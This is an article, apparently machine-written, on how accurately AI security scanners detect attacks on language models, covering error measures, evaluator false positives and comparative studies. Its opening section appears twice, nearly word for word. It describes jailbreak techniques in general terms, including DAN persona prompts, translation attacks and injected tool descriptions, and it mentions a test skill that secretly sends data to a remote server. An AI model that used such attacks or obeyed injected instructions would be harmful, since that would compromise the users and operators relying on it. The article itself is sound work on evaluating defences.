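# How accurate AI security scanners are: false positives, missed findings and comparative tests

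## What the scanners inspect and how their errors are counted

AI security scanners are programs that automatically look for security weaknesses in AI systems. Some test a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) or an application that contains one. Others examine the tools an AI agent can call, the written instructions it loads, or the file that stores a model's learned numbers. An agent is a language model that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages. Developers run scanners on their own systems, and public registries run them on the packages and models that strangers upload.

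A scanner flags possible weaknesses in a system. Some flags are false positives, and the scanner misses some real weaknesses. Both error rates depend on the scanner, its target and what counts as a weakness, which is harder to agree on for AI systems than for ordinary software.

### Four kinds of target

garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, tests live models and applications. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. garak does the same with prompts and responses.

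mcp-scan examines tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools (searching a mailbox, say) to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for such connections. Each tool carries a description in ordinary language, and the agent's model reads that description to decide when to use the tool. This gives an attacker an opening, because the model may treat text in the description as an instruction. Invariant Labs, which made mcp-scan, designed it to find the servers in a user's configuration files, collect their tool descriptions and check those both on the user's machine and with the company's own models. The security company Snyk now publishes the successor, Agent Scan, and according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* anyone who installs the old mcp-scan package gets the new program.

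An agent skill is a package containing a file of instructions, and sometimes scripts or reference material, that tells an agent how to do a task. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* checks these packages with several analyzers. One searches every file for suspicious patterns, one follows data through chains of shell commands, one follows data through Python code, and one uses a language model to interpret the instructions and scripts. The last two run only if the user asks for them, so two runs of Skill Scanner may involve rather different tests.

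picklescan examines model files. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and it is the default format for model weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face, in *Pickle Scanning*, warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code; the company hosts a large public collection of models, so the warning concerns its own shelves. picklescan goes through the instructions in the file and flags imports of dangerous functions, and it does this, as the security-training company 8kSec explains, without executing the file. The project's page, picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of a demonstration model with the name "totally-harmless-model". The scanner finds an import of `eval`, a function that executes whatever code it receives, and reports one infected file.

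garak learns about a model by running it. Skill Scanner and picklescan only read their targets (even the Skill Scanner analyzer with the name "behavioral" reads code and executes nothing). mcp-scan is a mixed case. Snyk warns that the current version starts local tool servers by executing the commands in the configuration file, since it has no other way to get the descriptions, and recommends a sandbox for servers the user does not trust. What it then judges is still mostly text.

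A scanner that reads code can find a branch that would run only once a year, but it has to infer what the code would do and why. For example, a dangerous import shows only what a file is able to do. A scanner that runs its target observes real behaviour, but only on the inputs it tries.

### How a live scan produces a score

In a live scan, the scanner sends the target an attack prompt, which is text meant to draw out something the target should not produce. An evaluator then examines the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. After many attempts, the scanner calculates the attack success rate by dividing successes by attempts. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found that all four scanners they studied use this design, pairing each attack in a collection with an evaluator.

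The "DAN" ("do anything now") attacks in garak are prompts meant to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions. The evaluator searches each response for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken", and counts a match as a success. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects several responses per prompt, ten by default according to the project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. With 84 prompts, the model would return 840 responses. If the evaluator counted 126 of them as successes, the attack success rate would be 15%, and garak would print FAIL beside the result. By NVIDIA's description, it would also print FAIL for one success in 840, so a single response wrongly counted as a success can turn a pass into a fail.

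(garak's vocabulary differs from most of the literature here. In garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* the part that judges a response is a "detector", and "evaluator" means the part that afterwards converts those judgments into pass and fail.)

The percentages are hard to compare. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, because scores from different sets of attacks share no scale. garak's calibration partly addresses this. According to the garak documentation, it compares the target's pass rate, which is one minus the attack success rate, with the mean and standard deviation of a reference group of models. It doesn't check whether the evaluator's verdicts were right.

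A scanner's results depend on those verdicts, which evaluators reach in different ways. Some match strings or patterns, as in the DAN example, while others, as Brokman and colleagues describe, use a second language model to classify the response. Matching is quick and gives the same answer every time, but it misses a model that complies with the attack without printing "DAN". False positives also occur. For example, garak includes a dummy target that returns only empty text, and NVIDIA notes that this target fails tests that require a model to refute a contentious claim.

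A language model is better at evaluating free text, but someone must decide what score counts as a successful attack. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, describes an evaluator that reads the whole conversation and scores the attack from 0 to 1. The default threshold is 0.3, which counts an attack as a success even if the agent only engaged with the request or leaked part of what the attacker wanted. Users can raise the threshold to 0.7 to count only substantial compromise, which may lower the attack success rate considerably even though the agent hasn't changed. The commercial scanner described in Palo Alto Networks' *Reports* goes further by letting users overrule individual verdicts and recompute the rate.

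### The error measures

Counting a scanner's errors requires ground truth, meaning labels from a source independent of the scanner, such as human readers, that mark each item as malicious or harmless. Each item then falls into one of four cells. In this invented example, a scanner examines 200 agent skills, 40 of which are malicious.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 true positives | 16 false positives | 46 |
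| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 144 true negatives | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 30 / 46, or 65%.
- **Recall** is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags: 30 / 40, or 75%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags: 16 / 160, or 10%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the false positive rate is 10%, but 16 of the 46 flags, about 35%, are wrong. A claim of "10% false positives" could mean either. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of malicious items in the batch, so it does not carry over from one collection of skills to another.

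Accuracy, the share of all items that the scanner gets right, is 174 / 200, or 87%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a scanner which never flags anything would score 80%. For this reason many tests report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The example has an F1 score of 0.70. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses F1 to rank garak's detectors and classes anything above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "Good". A detector can therefore be rated "Good" even if a third of its flags are wrong and it misses a quarter of what it should find. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but F1 weights precision and recall equally.

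The same table works for live scans, with responses as the items and "attack really succeeded" and "attack really failed" as the columns. The attack success rate is the share of responses that the evaluator flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it does not measure error.

Two counting choices can change these figures even if the scanner stays the same. Researchers may count a skill with twelve flags once or twelve times. They must also decide how to count failed scans, even when the scanner reports them separately, as picklescan does with its own return code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study of three scanners on a public registry of skills, counts errors and missing results as not flagged, so a crash on a malicious skill counts as a miss. Excluding such skills instead raises the scanner's measured recall.

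### Correct, relevant and agreed

A flag can be correct and still not matter. Suppose garak reports that a model writes malware on request, and a person confirms that it does. That may be a serious problem in a public chatbot, but it is the model's purpose in a laboratory that produces test samples for antivirus software. Derczynski and colleagues go further and hold that there is no failure to find if nobody has set a policy for the model. I would not go that far for a model that leaks passwords, but I agree that whether a flag matters depends on context.

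## What the scanners inspect and how their errors are counted

AI security scanners are programs that automatically look for security weaknesses in AI systems. Some test a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) or an application that contains one. Others examine the parts around a model: the tools an AI agent can call, the written instructions it loads, and the file that stores the model's learned numbers. An agent is a language model that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages. Developers scan their own systems, and public registries scan the packages and models that strangers upload.

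A scanner flags what it identifies as weaknesses. Some of these flags are false positives, and the scanner can also miss real weaknesses. The rates of both errors depend on the scanner, its target and how "weakness" is defined, which is harder to agree on for AI systems than for ordinary software.

### Four kinds of target

garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, tests live models and applications. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. garak does the same with prompts and responses.

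mcp-scan examines tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools (searching a mailbox, say) to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for such connections. Each tool carries a description in ordinary language, which the agent's model reads. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, point out that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and this gives an attacker an opening. Invariant Labs, which made mcp-scan, designed it to find the servers in a user's configuration files, collect their tool descriptions and check those both on the user's machine and with the company's own models. The security company Snyk now publishes the successor, Agent Scan, and according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* anyone who installs the old mcp-scan package gets the new program.

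An agent skill is a package containing a file of instructions for a task and sometimes scripts or reference material. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* checks these packages with several analyzers. One matches suspicious patterns in every file, one follows data through chains of shell commands, one traces data through Python code, and one uses a language model to interpret the instructions and scripts. The Python and language-model analyzers run only if the user asks for them, so two people using Skill Scanner may run different tests.

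picklescan examines model files. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and it is the default format for model weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Hugging Face, in *Pickle Scanning*, warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. picklescan goes through the instructions in the file and flags imports of dangerous functions, and it does this, as the security-training company 8kSec explains, without executing the file. The project's page, picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of a demonstration model with the name "totally-harmless-model". The scanner finds an import of `eval`, a function that executes whatever code it receives, and reports one infected file.

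garak learns about a model by running it. Skill Scanner and picklescan only read their targets (even the Skill Scanner analyzer with the name "behavioral" reads code and executes nothing). mcp-scan is a mixed case. Snyk warns that the current version starts local tool servers by executing the commands in the configuration file, since it needs the servers running to get the descriptions, and recommends a sandbox for servers the user does not trust. What it then checks is text, such as tool names and descriptions.

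A scanner that reads code can find a branch that would execute only once a year, but it has to infer what the code would do and why. A scanner that runs its target observes real behaviour, but only on the inputs it tests.

### How a live scan produces a score

In a live scan, the scanner sends the target an attack prompt, a text meant to draw out something the target should not produce. An evaluator then decides from the target's response whether the attack succeeded. After many such rounds, the scanner calculates the attack success rate by dividing successes by attempts. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found that all four scanners they studied had a collection of attacks, each paired with an evaluator.

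garak's "DAN" (short for "do anything now") attacks, for example, use prompts meant to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. The evaluator searches each response for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" and counts a match as a success. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects several responses per prompt, ten by default according to NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. If a set of 84 prompts produces 840 responses and the evaluator counts 126 of them as successes, the attack success rate is 15%, and garak prints FAIL beside the result. By NVIDIA's description, it would also print FAIL for one success in 840, so a single mistaken verdict is enough to turn a pass into a fail.

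(garak's vocabulary is its own here. In garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* the part that judges a response is a "detector", and "evaluator" means the part that afterwards converts those judgments into pass and fail.)

The percentages are hard to compare. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, because scores from different sets of attacks share no scale. Calibration partly solves this. According to the garak documentation, the scanner scores the target's pass rate (one minus the attack success rate) relative to the mean and standard deviation of a reference group of models. This shows how the model compares with its peers, but not whether the evaluator's verdicts were right.

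Evaluators reach those verdicts in different ways. Some match strings or patterns, as in the DAN example, while others use a second language model to classify the response, as Brokman and colleagues describe. Matching gives the same answer every time, but it misses a model that complies with the attack without printing "DAN". Evaluators can also produce false positives. garak includes a dummy target that returns only empty text, and NVIDIA notes that this target fails tests in which a model must refute a contentious claim to pass.

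A language model can evaluate free text, but someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, describes an evaluator that reads the whole conversation and scores the attack from 0 to 1. The default threshold is 0.3, which counts an attack as a success even if the agent only engaged with the request or leaked part of what the attacker wanted. A user who wants to count only substantial compromise can raise the threshold to 0.7, and the attack success rate may then fall considerably even though the agent hasn't changed. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports* explains that users of the company's commercial scanner can overrule the evaluator's verdict and recompute the rate.

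### The error measures

Counting a scanner's errors requires ground truth, meaning labels from a source independent of the scanner, such as human readers, that mark each item as malicious or harmless. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the scanner flagged it. In this invented example, a scanner examines 200 agent skills, 40 of which are malicious.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
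|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 true positives | 16 false positives | 46 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 144 true negatives | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 30 / 46, or 65%.
- Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags: 30 / 40, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner flags: 16 / 160, or 10%.

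The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the rate is 10%, but 16 of 46 flags, about 35%, are wrong. A claim of "10% false positives" could mean either quantity. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of malicious items in the batch, so a figure measured on one collection of skills does not carry over to another.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the scanner gets right, is 174 / 200, or 87%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a scanner which never flags anything would score 80%. F1 avoids this by combining precision and recall:

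F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The example gives an F1 of 0.70. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks garak's own detectors by F1 and classes scores above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "Good". A detector can therefore be rated "Good" while a third of its flags are wrong and it misses a quarter of what it should find. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but F1 weights precision and recall equally.

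The same table works for live scans, with responses as the items and "attack really succeeded" and "attack really failed" as the columns. The attack success rate is the share of responses that the evaluator flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it is not an error measure.

The way researchers count results can change these figures even when the scanner stays the same. They may count a skill with twelve flags once or twelve times. They must also decide how to count failed scans, for which picklescan returns a separate code. Koc and colleagues count errors and missing results as not flagged, so a scanner that crashes on a malicious skill is counted as having missed it. Excluding such items instead makes the scanner's recall look better.

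### Correct flags, flags that matter, and agreement

A scanner can correctly flag behavior that is not a problem where the model is used. For example, garak may report that a model writes malware on request, and a person may confirm it. That may be a serious problem in a public chatbot, but not in a laboratory that uses the model to produce test samples for antivirus software. Derczynski and colleagues take the strict view that if nobody has set a policy for a model, there is no failure mode, and harmful output from it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue".

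garak's developers have begun to build context into the scanner itself. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026) describes a feature that lets users choose which behaviours to test for. The design also calls for a check on whether the model shows the behaviour with no attack at all, since an elaborate trick proves little if a plain request gets the same result. As of July 2026 the developers call the feature experimental and incomplete.

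Without ground truth, counting how often two scanners agree does not show which one is right. Koc and colleagues compared several scanners on the same skills, including VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines on the files in a package, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which analyses a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. If a skill has clean code but its instructions give the agent far more authority than the task needs, SkillSpector may flag it and VirusTotal may not, and neither has made a mistake about what it inspects. Scanners can also agree and both be wrong, because two that share a list of patterns will agree on every error in the list. Koc and colleagues therefore treat a flag as evidence to weigh.

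### What a clean report shows

A report with no flags means only that the scanner's tests found nothing. Cisco's documentation states this as "No findings ≠ no risk", and picklescan's success code means that the scan "did not find malware". Skill Scanner sets `is_safe` to true whenever there are no flags of high or critical severity, so a skill with several medium-severity flags still counts as safe.

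A live scan can miss a weakness at any step. The scanner's collection may lack an attack that would expose it; Derczynski and colleagues consider it impossible to know the full set of weaknesses even for a single model. The evaluator may overlook a successful attack. Or an attack that sometimes works may happen to fail during the scan. If a prompt works on 5% of tries, and the tries are independent, then ten tries will all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A scanner that tries the prompt ten times will therefore usually report nothing for it, even with a perfect evaluator.

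Researchers at Snyk tested Skill Defender, a community-made scanner that reads its targets, on a skill they had written themselves. The skill looked like a deployment tool for Vercel, a web-hosting platform, but quietly sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. Skill Defender returned "CLEAN. 0 findings." Snyk sells a competing product, and one test skill is too few to show how often Skill Defender misses threats.

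### Why ordinary vulnerability labels fit poorly

A conventional software vulnerability is typically a defect in a particular version of a program. Anyone with that version can usually reproduce it, and a fix removes it. A language model's outputs, however, vary from one try to the next, and operators update deployed models, sometimes from day to day. A label on a stored response therefore stays valid, while a label on the model itself is closer to a statement of how often it fails on a certain date.

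People also disagree about what counts as harm. Brokman and colleagues concede that an "invalid" response may be a subjective category. They had to label responses by hand because the scanners came with no ground truth, and their annotators had to understand the goal of each attack before they could judge whether it had worked. If a response opens with a refusal and then supplies half of the requested recipe, two careful readers could label it differently. An evaluator that matched one reader's label would then be counted as wrong under the other's.

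People often install skills for the same powers that make them dangerous. Koc and colleagues argue that a high-risk skill can be legitimate if its makers document and sign it and its users deploy it in a suitable setting. They also argue that a skill with harmless code can be a risk because of the authority it gives the agent. In their view, trust depends on how a skill's declared purpose relates to the authority it requests and the place where it runs. For example, Snyk's test skill, a fake deployment tool, sent data to a remote server. Legitimate deployment tools have to do this too, so the network connection alone doesn't show whether a skill is malicious. The test skill was malicious because it sent data the user had no reason to expect it to send.

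## How error rates turn into false alarms and wrong scores

A scanner's precision depends on its recall, its false positive rate and the prevalence of real weaknesses. Bayes' rule combines the three:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all items that are real weaknesses and that the scanner flags. The denominator is the share of all items that the scanner flags, including harmless ones.

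### Why most flags can be wrong

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply the rule to the pattern-matching evaluators that come with most tools for attacking language models automatically. They put recall at roughly 0.9 and the false positive rate at roughly 0.3, because modern models constantly produce the trigger phrases (an agreeable opening, say, or the first line of a numbered list) in harmless replies. Suppose 5% of attacks really succeed. Then in 1,000 attempts:

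- 50 attacks succeed, and the evaluator flags 45 of them.
- 950 attacks fail, and the evaluator flags 285 of them anyway.
- Of the 330 flags, 45 are correct, so precision is about 14%.

A scanner that detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones would report an attack success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%. Both error rates are estimates, and the result is a model prediction for 1,000 attempts. The estimates aren't far-fetched, though. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

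Better recall would hardly help, since an evaluator that caught all 50 successful attacks would still have a precision of only 15%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 30% to below 5%. How often attacks succeed matters just as much. When half of all attacks succeed, as they might against a weak model, the original evaluator has a precision of 75%. So as developers make a model safer, a larger share of the flags will be false.

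This is also a reason to be careful with F1 scores. The garak documentation has a sample entry for a detector that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 25% of harmless responses. Its F1 is 0.85, which is "Excellent" on garak's scale. If only 5% of responses were real failures, 16% of the detector's flags would be correct.

A second evaluator can check the flags from the first. Noumi and colleagues suppose that it has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and that its errors are independent of the first evaluator's. It would then keep about 38 of the 45 true flags and 29 of the 285 false ones, raising precision to 57%. But the pair would miss about 12 of the 50 real successes, compared with 5 for the first evaluator alone. If the second evaluator makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes no false flags and precision does not improve. Noumi and colleagues warn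 that this can happen when both evaluators are the same model with different prompts.

Attack attempts that the evaluator can't judge also distort the figures. A model provider may block a response or cut it short, and Noumi and colleagues expect this to happen more often when an attack is working. Suppose the evaluator can't judge 30% of the real successes and 5% of the failures, and the scanner records all of these as failed attacks. Effective recall drops from 0.9 to 0.63 while the false positive rate barely changes, so precision falls from 14% to 10%. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting unjudged attempts as a separate outcome.

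### From the true rate to the reported rate

The reported attack success rate counts true and false flags together:

reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

With a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, the reported rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true rate. It would be 30% for a model that never gives in and 90% for one that always does. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates to illustrate how language models grade answers as correct or incorrect.

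The evaluator's errors also make real differences look smaller. If developers halve the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 33% to 31.5%. That 1.5-point drop is about one standard error for a scan of 1,000 independent attempts, so the improvement could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

### Correcting a score

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

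true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this formula gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, which is correct. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting prevalence estimates from imperfect tests.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in the rates it uses. If the false positive rate is really 0.30 but someone estimates it at 0.25, the corrected figure is 12%, more than twice the true figure. If they estimate it at 0.35, the corrected figure is −4%, which is impossible.

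People usually estimate the rates by labelling a sample of responses by hand and comparing the labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. For the 1,000 attempts above, with 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, their formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 18%. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so labelling more failed attacks would narrow it most.

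The correction divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, known as Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies errors more. If recall is 0.35 and the false positive rate is 0.30, J is 0.05, and a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. If the two rates are equal, the evaluator flags successes and failures equally often, so the reported rate is the same whatever the true rate is. J is then zero, and the corrected rate can't be calculated.

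*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found some low values of J for language models grading other models' answers to exam questions. For one grader and one model's biology answers, J was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247, so the grader may have been no better than chance. The same grader had a J of 0.397 on that model's mathematics answers. Fiedler argues that when J is low, people should often be more cautious about all the estimates, not just switch to another correction method.

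Unlike precision, the correction still works when the share of successes differs between the labelled sample and the scan, as Lee and colleagues show. However, the evaluator must treat successes the same way in both, and likewise failures. That condition is demanding for attacks on language models, because a new attack may produce responses quite unlike those in the labelled sample.

A reported rate of zero isn't reassuring by itself, because an evaluator that recognises no successful attacks will report 0% against any model. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a language model that checks conversations with transaction-handling agents, concludes that without independent human data, a reported rate of zero doesn't limit how high the true rate could be.

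### More attempts, more false successes

Many tests make several attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if the evaluator flags any of the responses. If the false positive rate is f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)^K

With a false positive rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A scanner that tried 100 requests against a model that never gave in would report about 64 successes. Even a false positive rate of 1% produces false successes on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions.)

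Real evaluators often repeat their mistakes on similar responses. Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags half the responses to one request in ten and none of the responses to the others. Its average false positive rate is still 5%, but after 20 attempts it reports false successes on only about 10% of requests. It still produces an average of one false flag per request, but the flags fall on fewer requests.

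Correlation also makes requiring more than one flag less useful. With independent errors, requiring two flags in 20 attempts cuts the chance of a false success from 64% to 26%, and requiring three cuts it to 8%. With the clustered errors, these requirements barely lower the chance, because the affected requests get about ten false flags each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success. In one of its comparisons, an attack that samples many responses per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most of the repeated runs contained several harmful responses. Its check used two people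 to grade 400 responses that an evaluator had counted as successes. A score based on one flag in a hundred responses is therefore much less trustworthy than one based on thirty.

Repetition also uncovers real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, all three of their evaluators reported 0%. With 100 responses per request, the rates were:

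| Evaluator | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no refusal phrase found) | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Some of the extra successes under keyword matching were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. The manual figure is one author's subjective judgment, but it suggests that much of the rise from 0% was real.

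### How a ranking reverses

If an evaluator had the same two error rates on every model, its scores would be wrong but, apart from chance, they would still put the models in the right order (as long as recall exceeded the false positive rate). Equal accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each give in to 50% of attacks, and an evaluator that is 80% accurate on both. It reports 46% for system A and 60% for system B. Those figures imply the following rates:

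| | Recall | False positive rate | Reported rate at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% |

Suppose A is actually the weaker system, with a true rate of 55% against 45% for B. The reported rates would be 49% for A and 57% for B, so the scores would rank them in the wrong order. The order would be right only if A's true rate were more than 23 percentage points above B's.

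Correcting both scores with error rates measured only on B widens the false gap from 8 points to 13, because B correctly comes out at 45% but A comes out at 32%. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real exam data, where a shared correction gave a negative estimate, with high confidence, for a difference that was actually positive. Labelling a separate sample for each model avoids the problem but costs more.

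Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found two evaluators that disagreed about which model was weaker. They ran one attack on two Llama models, collected 520 responses from each, and had one author label them all:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

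The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses labelled as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the gap under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Overall, OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes and the annotator counted 48, but only 13 responses were on both lists.

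The scoring method can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models. One attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the responses back. It ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the language-model evaluator, with 2.7%. Of 50 final responses to this attack that they checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal.

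No evaluator was consistently the strictest. The translation attack scored 62.7% with the trained classifier. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, scored 0% with the classifier but 37.3% with the language-model evaluator. The study had no independent labels for individual responses, so its results don't show how much of the disagreement is error and how much comes from different definitions of success. The language model that did the final scoring had also helped construct or guide two of the attacks.

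Changing the number of responses allowed per request also reversed a ranking, this time under a single evaluator. On Vicuna, another small model, DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewording attack scored 16%. They had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

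### One score, several true rates

Without measured error rates, the formulas only show what would follow from an assumption. A reported rate of 33% fits all of these cases:

| Recall | False positive rate | True rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 29% | 78% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 51% | 93% |

In the first row, most of the flags are false and the model resists nearly every attack. In the third row, nearly all the flags are correct and the scanner understates the problem. Running more attacks would make the 33% figure more precise but would not show which row applies.

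The scanner garak publishes a file of precision and recall figures for its detectors. The January 2026 sample in its documentation lists 38 detectors as evaluated. The developers say they have not evaluated every detector and that some of the labels come from language models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting an evaluator's performance separately for each target and each attack, because a single average can hide differences that reverse a ranking.

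## Four open-source scanners run against the same four models

Interpreting a scanner's reported success rate requires knowing how often the scanner is wrong, but scanners seldom come with measured error rates. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe tried to measure these rates for four open-source scanners: garak, Giskard (from the company of the same name), PyRIT (Microsoft) and CyberSecEval (Meta). They ran all four against Command R (Cohere), LLaMA 3 8B (Meta), Mistral Small (Mistral AI) and GPT-4o (OpenAI), and labelled 1,045 of the responses by hand.

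The results are out of date, because the team tested 2024 builds, only months after the first releases of garak and PyRIT. PyRIT could not yet produce a report, and some of the PyRIT and Giskard attacks came only as instructions, so the team had to build them. Brokman and colleagues presented the study at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists PyRIT, garak and CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted tools. It also lists promptfoo, which was one of the 15 candidates in the Fujitsu study but not one of the four selected.

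The four scanners differ in how they produce attacks and judge responses. garak mostly sends fixed prompts and matches strings in the responses. CyberSecEval also uses fixed prompts, and it checks any code the model writes against rules for insecure programming. Giskard uses fixed tests for some attacks. In its other tests, one language model lists the requirements a safe answer should meet, another writes the attack, and a third checks the response against the list. PyRIT uses language models to write the attacks and score the responses, and the user can rewrite their instructions. It can also hold a conversation with the target, and the scoring model decides after each reply whether to continue.

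Brokman and colleagues place the tools on a spectrum from "ready-to-use" (garak, CyberSecEval) to "do-it-yourself" (PyRIT). CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, a survey from a policy institute at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes benchmarks from harnesses. A do-it-yourself tool's score depends partly on who set up the scan, so PyRIT's scores in the Brokman study partly measure the Fujitsu team's own attacks.

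### One model, four scores

The table of results covers 5,475 prompts, 72% of them from garak. Jailbreaks are the only group of attacks for which all four scanners have results:

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73.0% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Giskard | 90 | 56.7% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% |
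| PyRIT | 310 | 8.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% | 9.0% |

Garak reported that most jailbreaks worked on Command R, while PyRIT reported that few did. Three of the scanners ranked Command R as the weakest model, but PyRIT ranked Mistral Small as the weakest. Only Giskard found GPT-4o the most resistant, and there GPT-4o led LLaMA 3 by just two responses out of 90.

Each scanner used its own prompts and its own evaluator, so these gaps reflect at least three differences: how strong the attacks are, how many kinds of attack the prompts cover, and what mistakes the evaluator makes.

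The scanners also count different events as a jailbreak. Many of garak's prompts are designed to make the model adopt an unrestricted persona, while CyberSecEval's are designed to extract sensitive information. Giskard's group includes a test that adds control characters, such as a carriage return, to the input and checks whether the output changes much. Such a change shows a robustness problem, but few people would call it a jailbreak. According to the study's supplement, only 35 of Giskard's 90 prompts were prompt injections, so the rest were presumably control-character tests.

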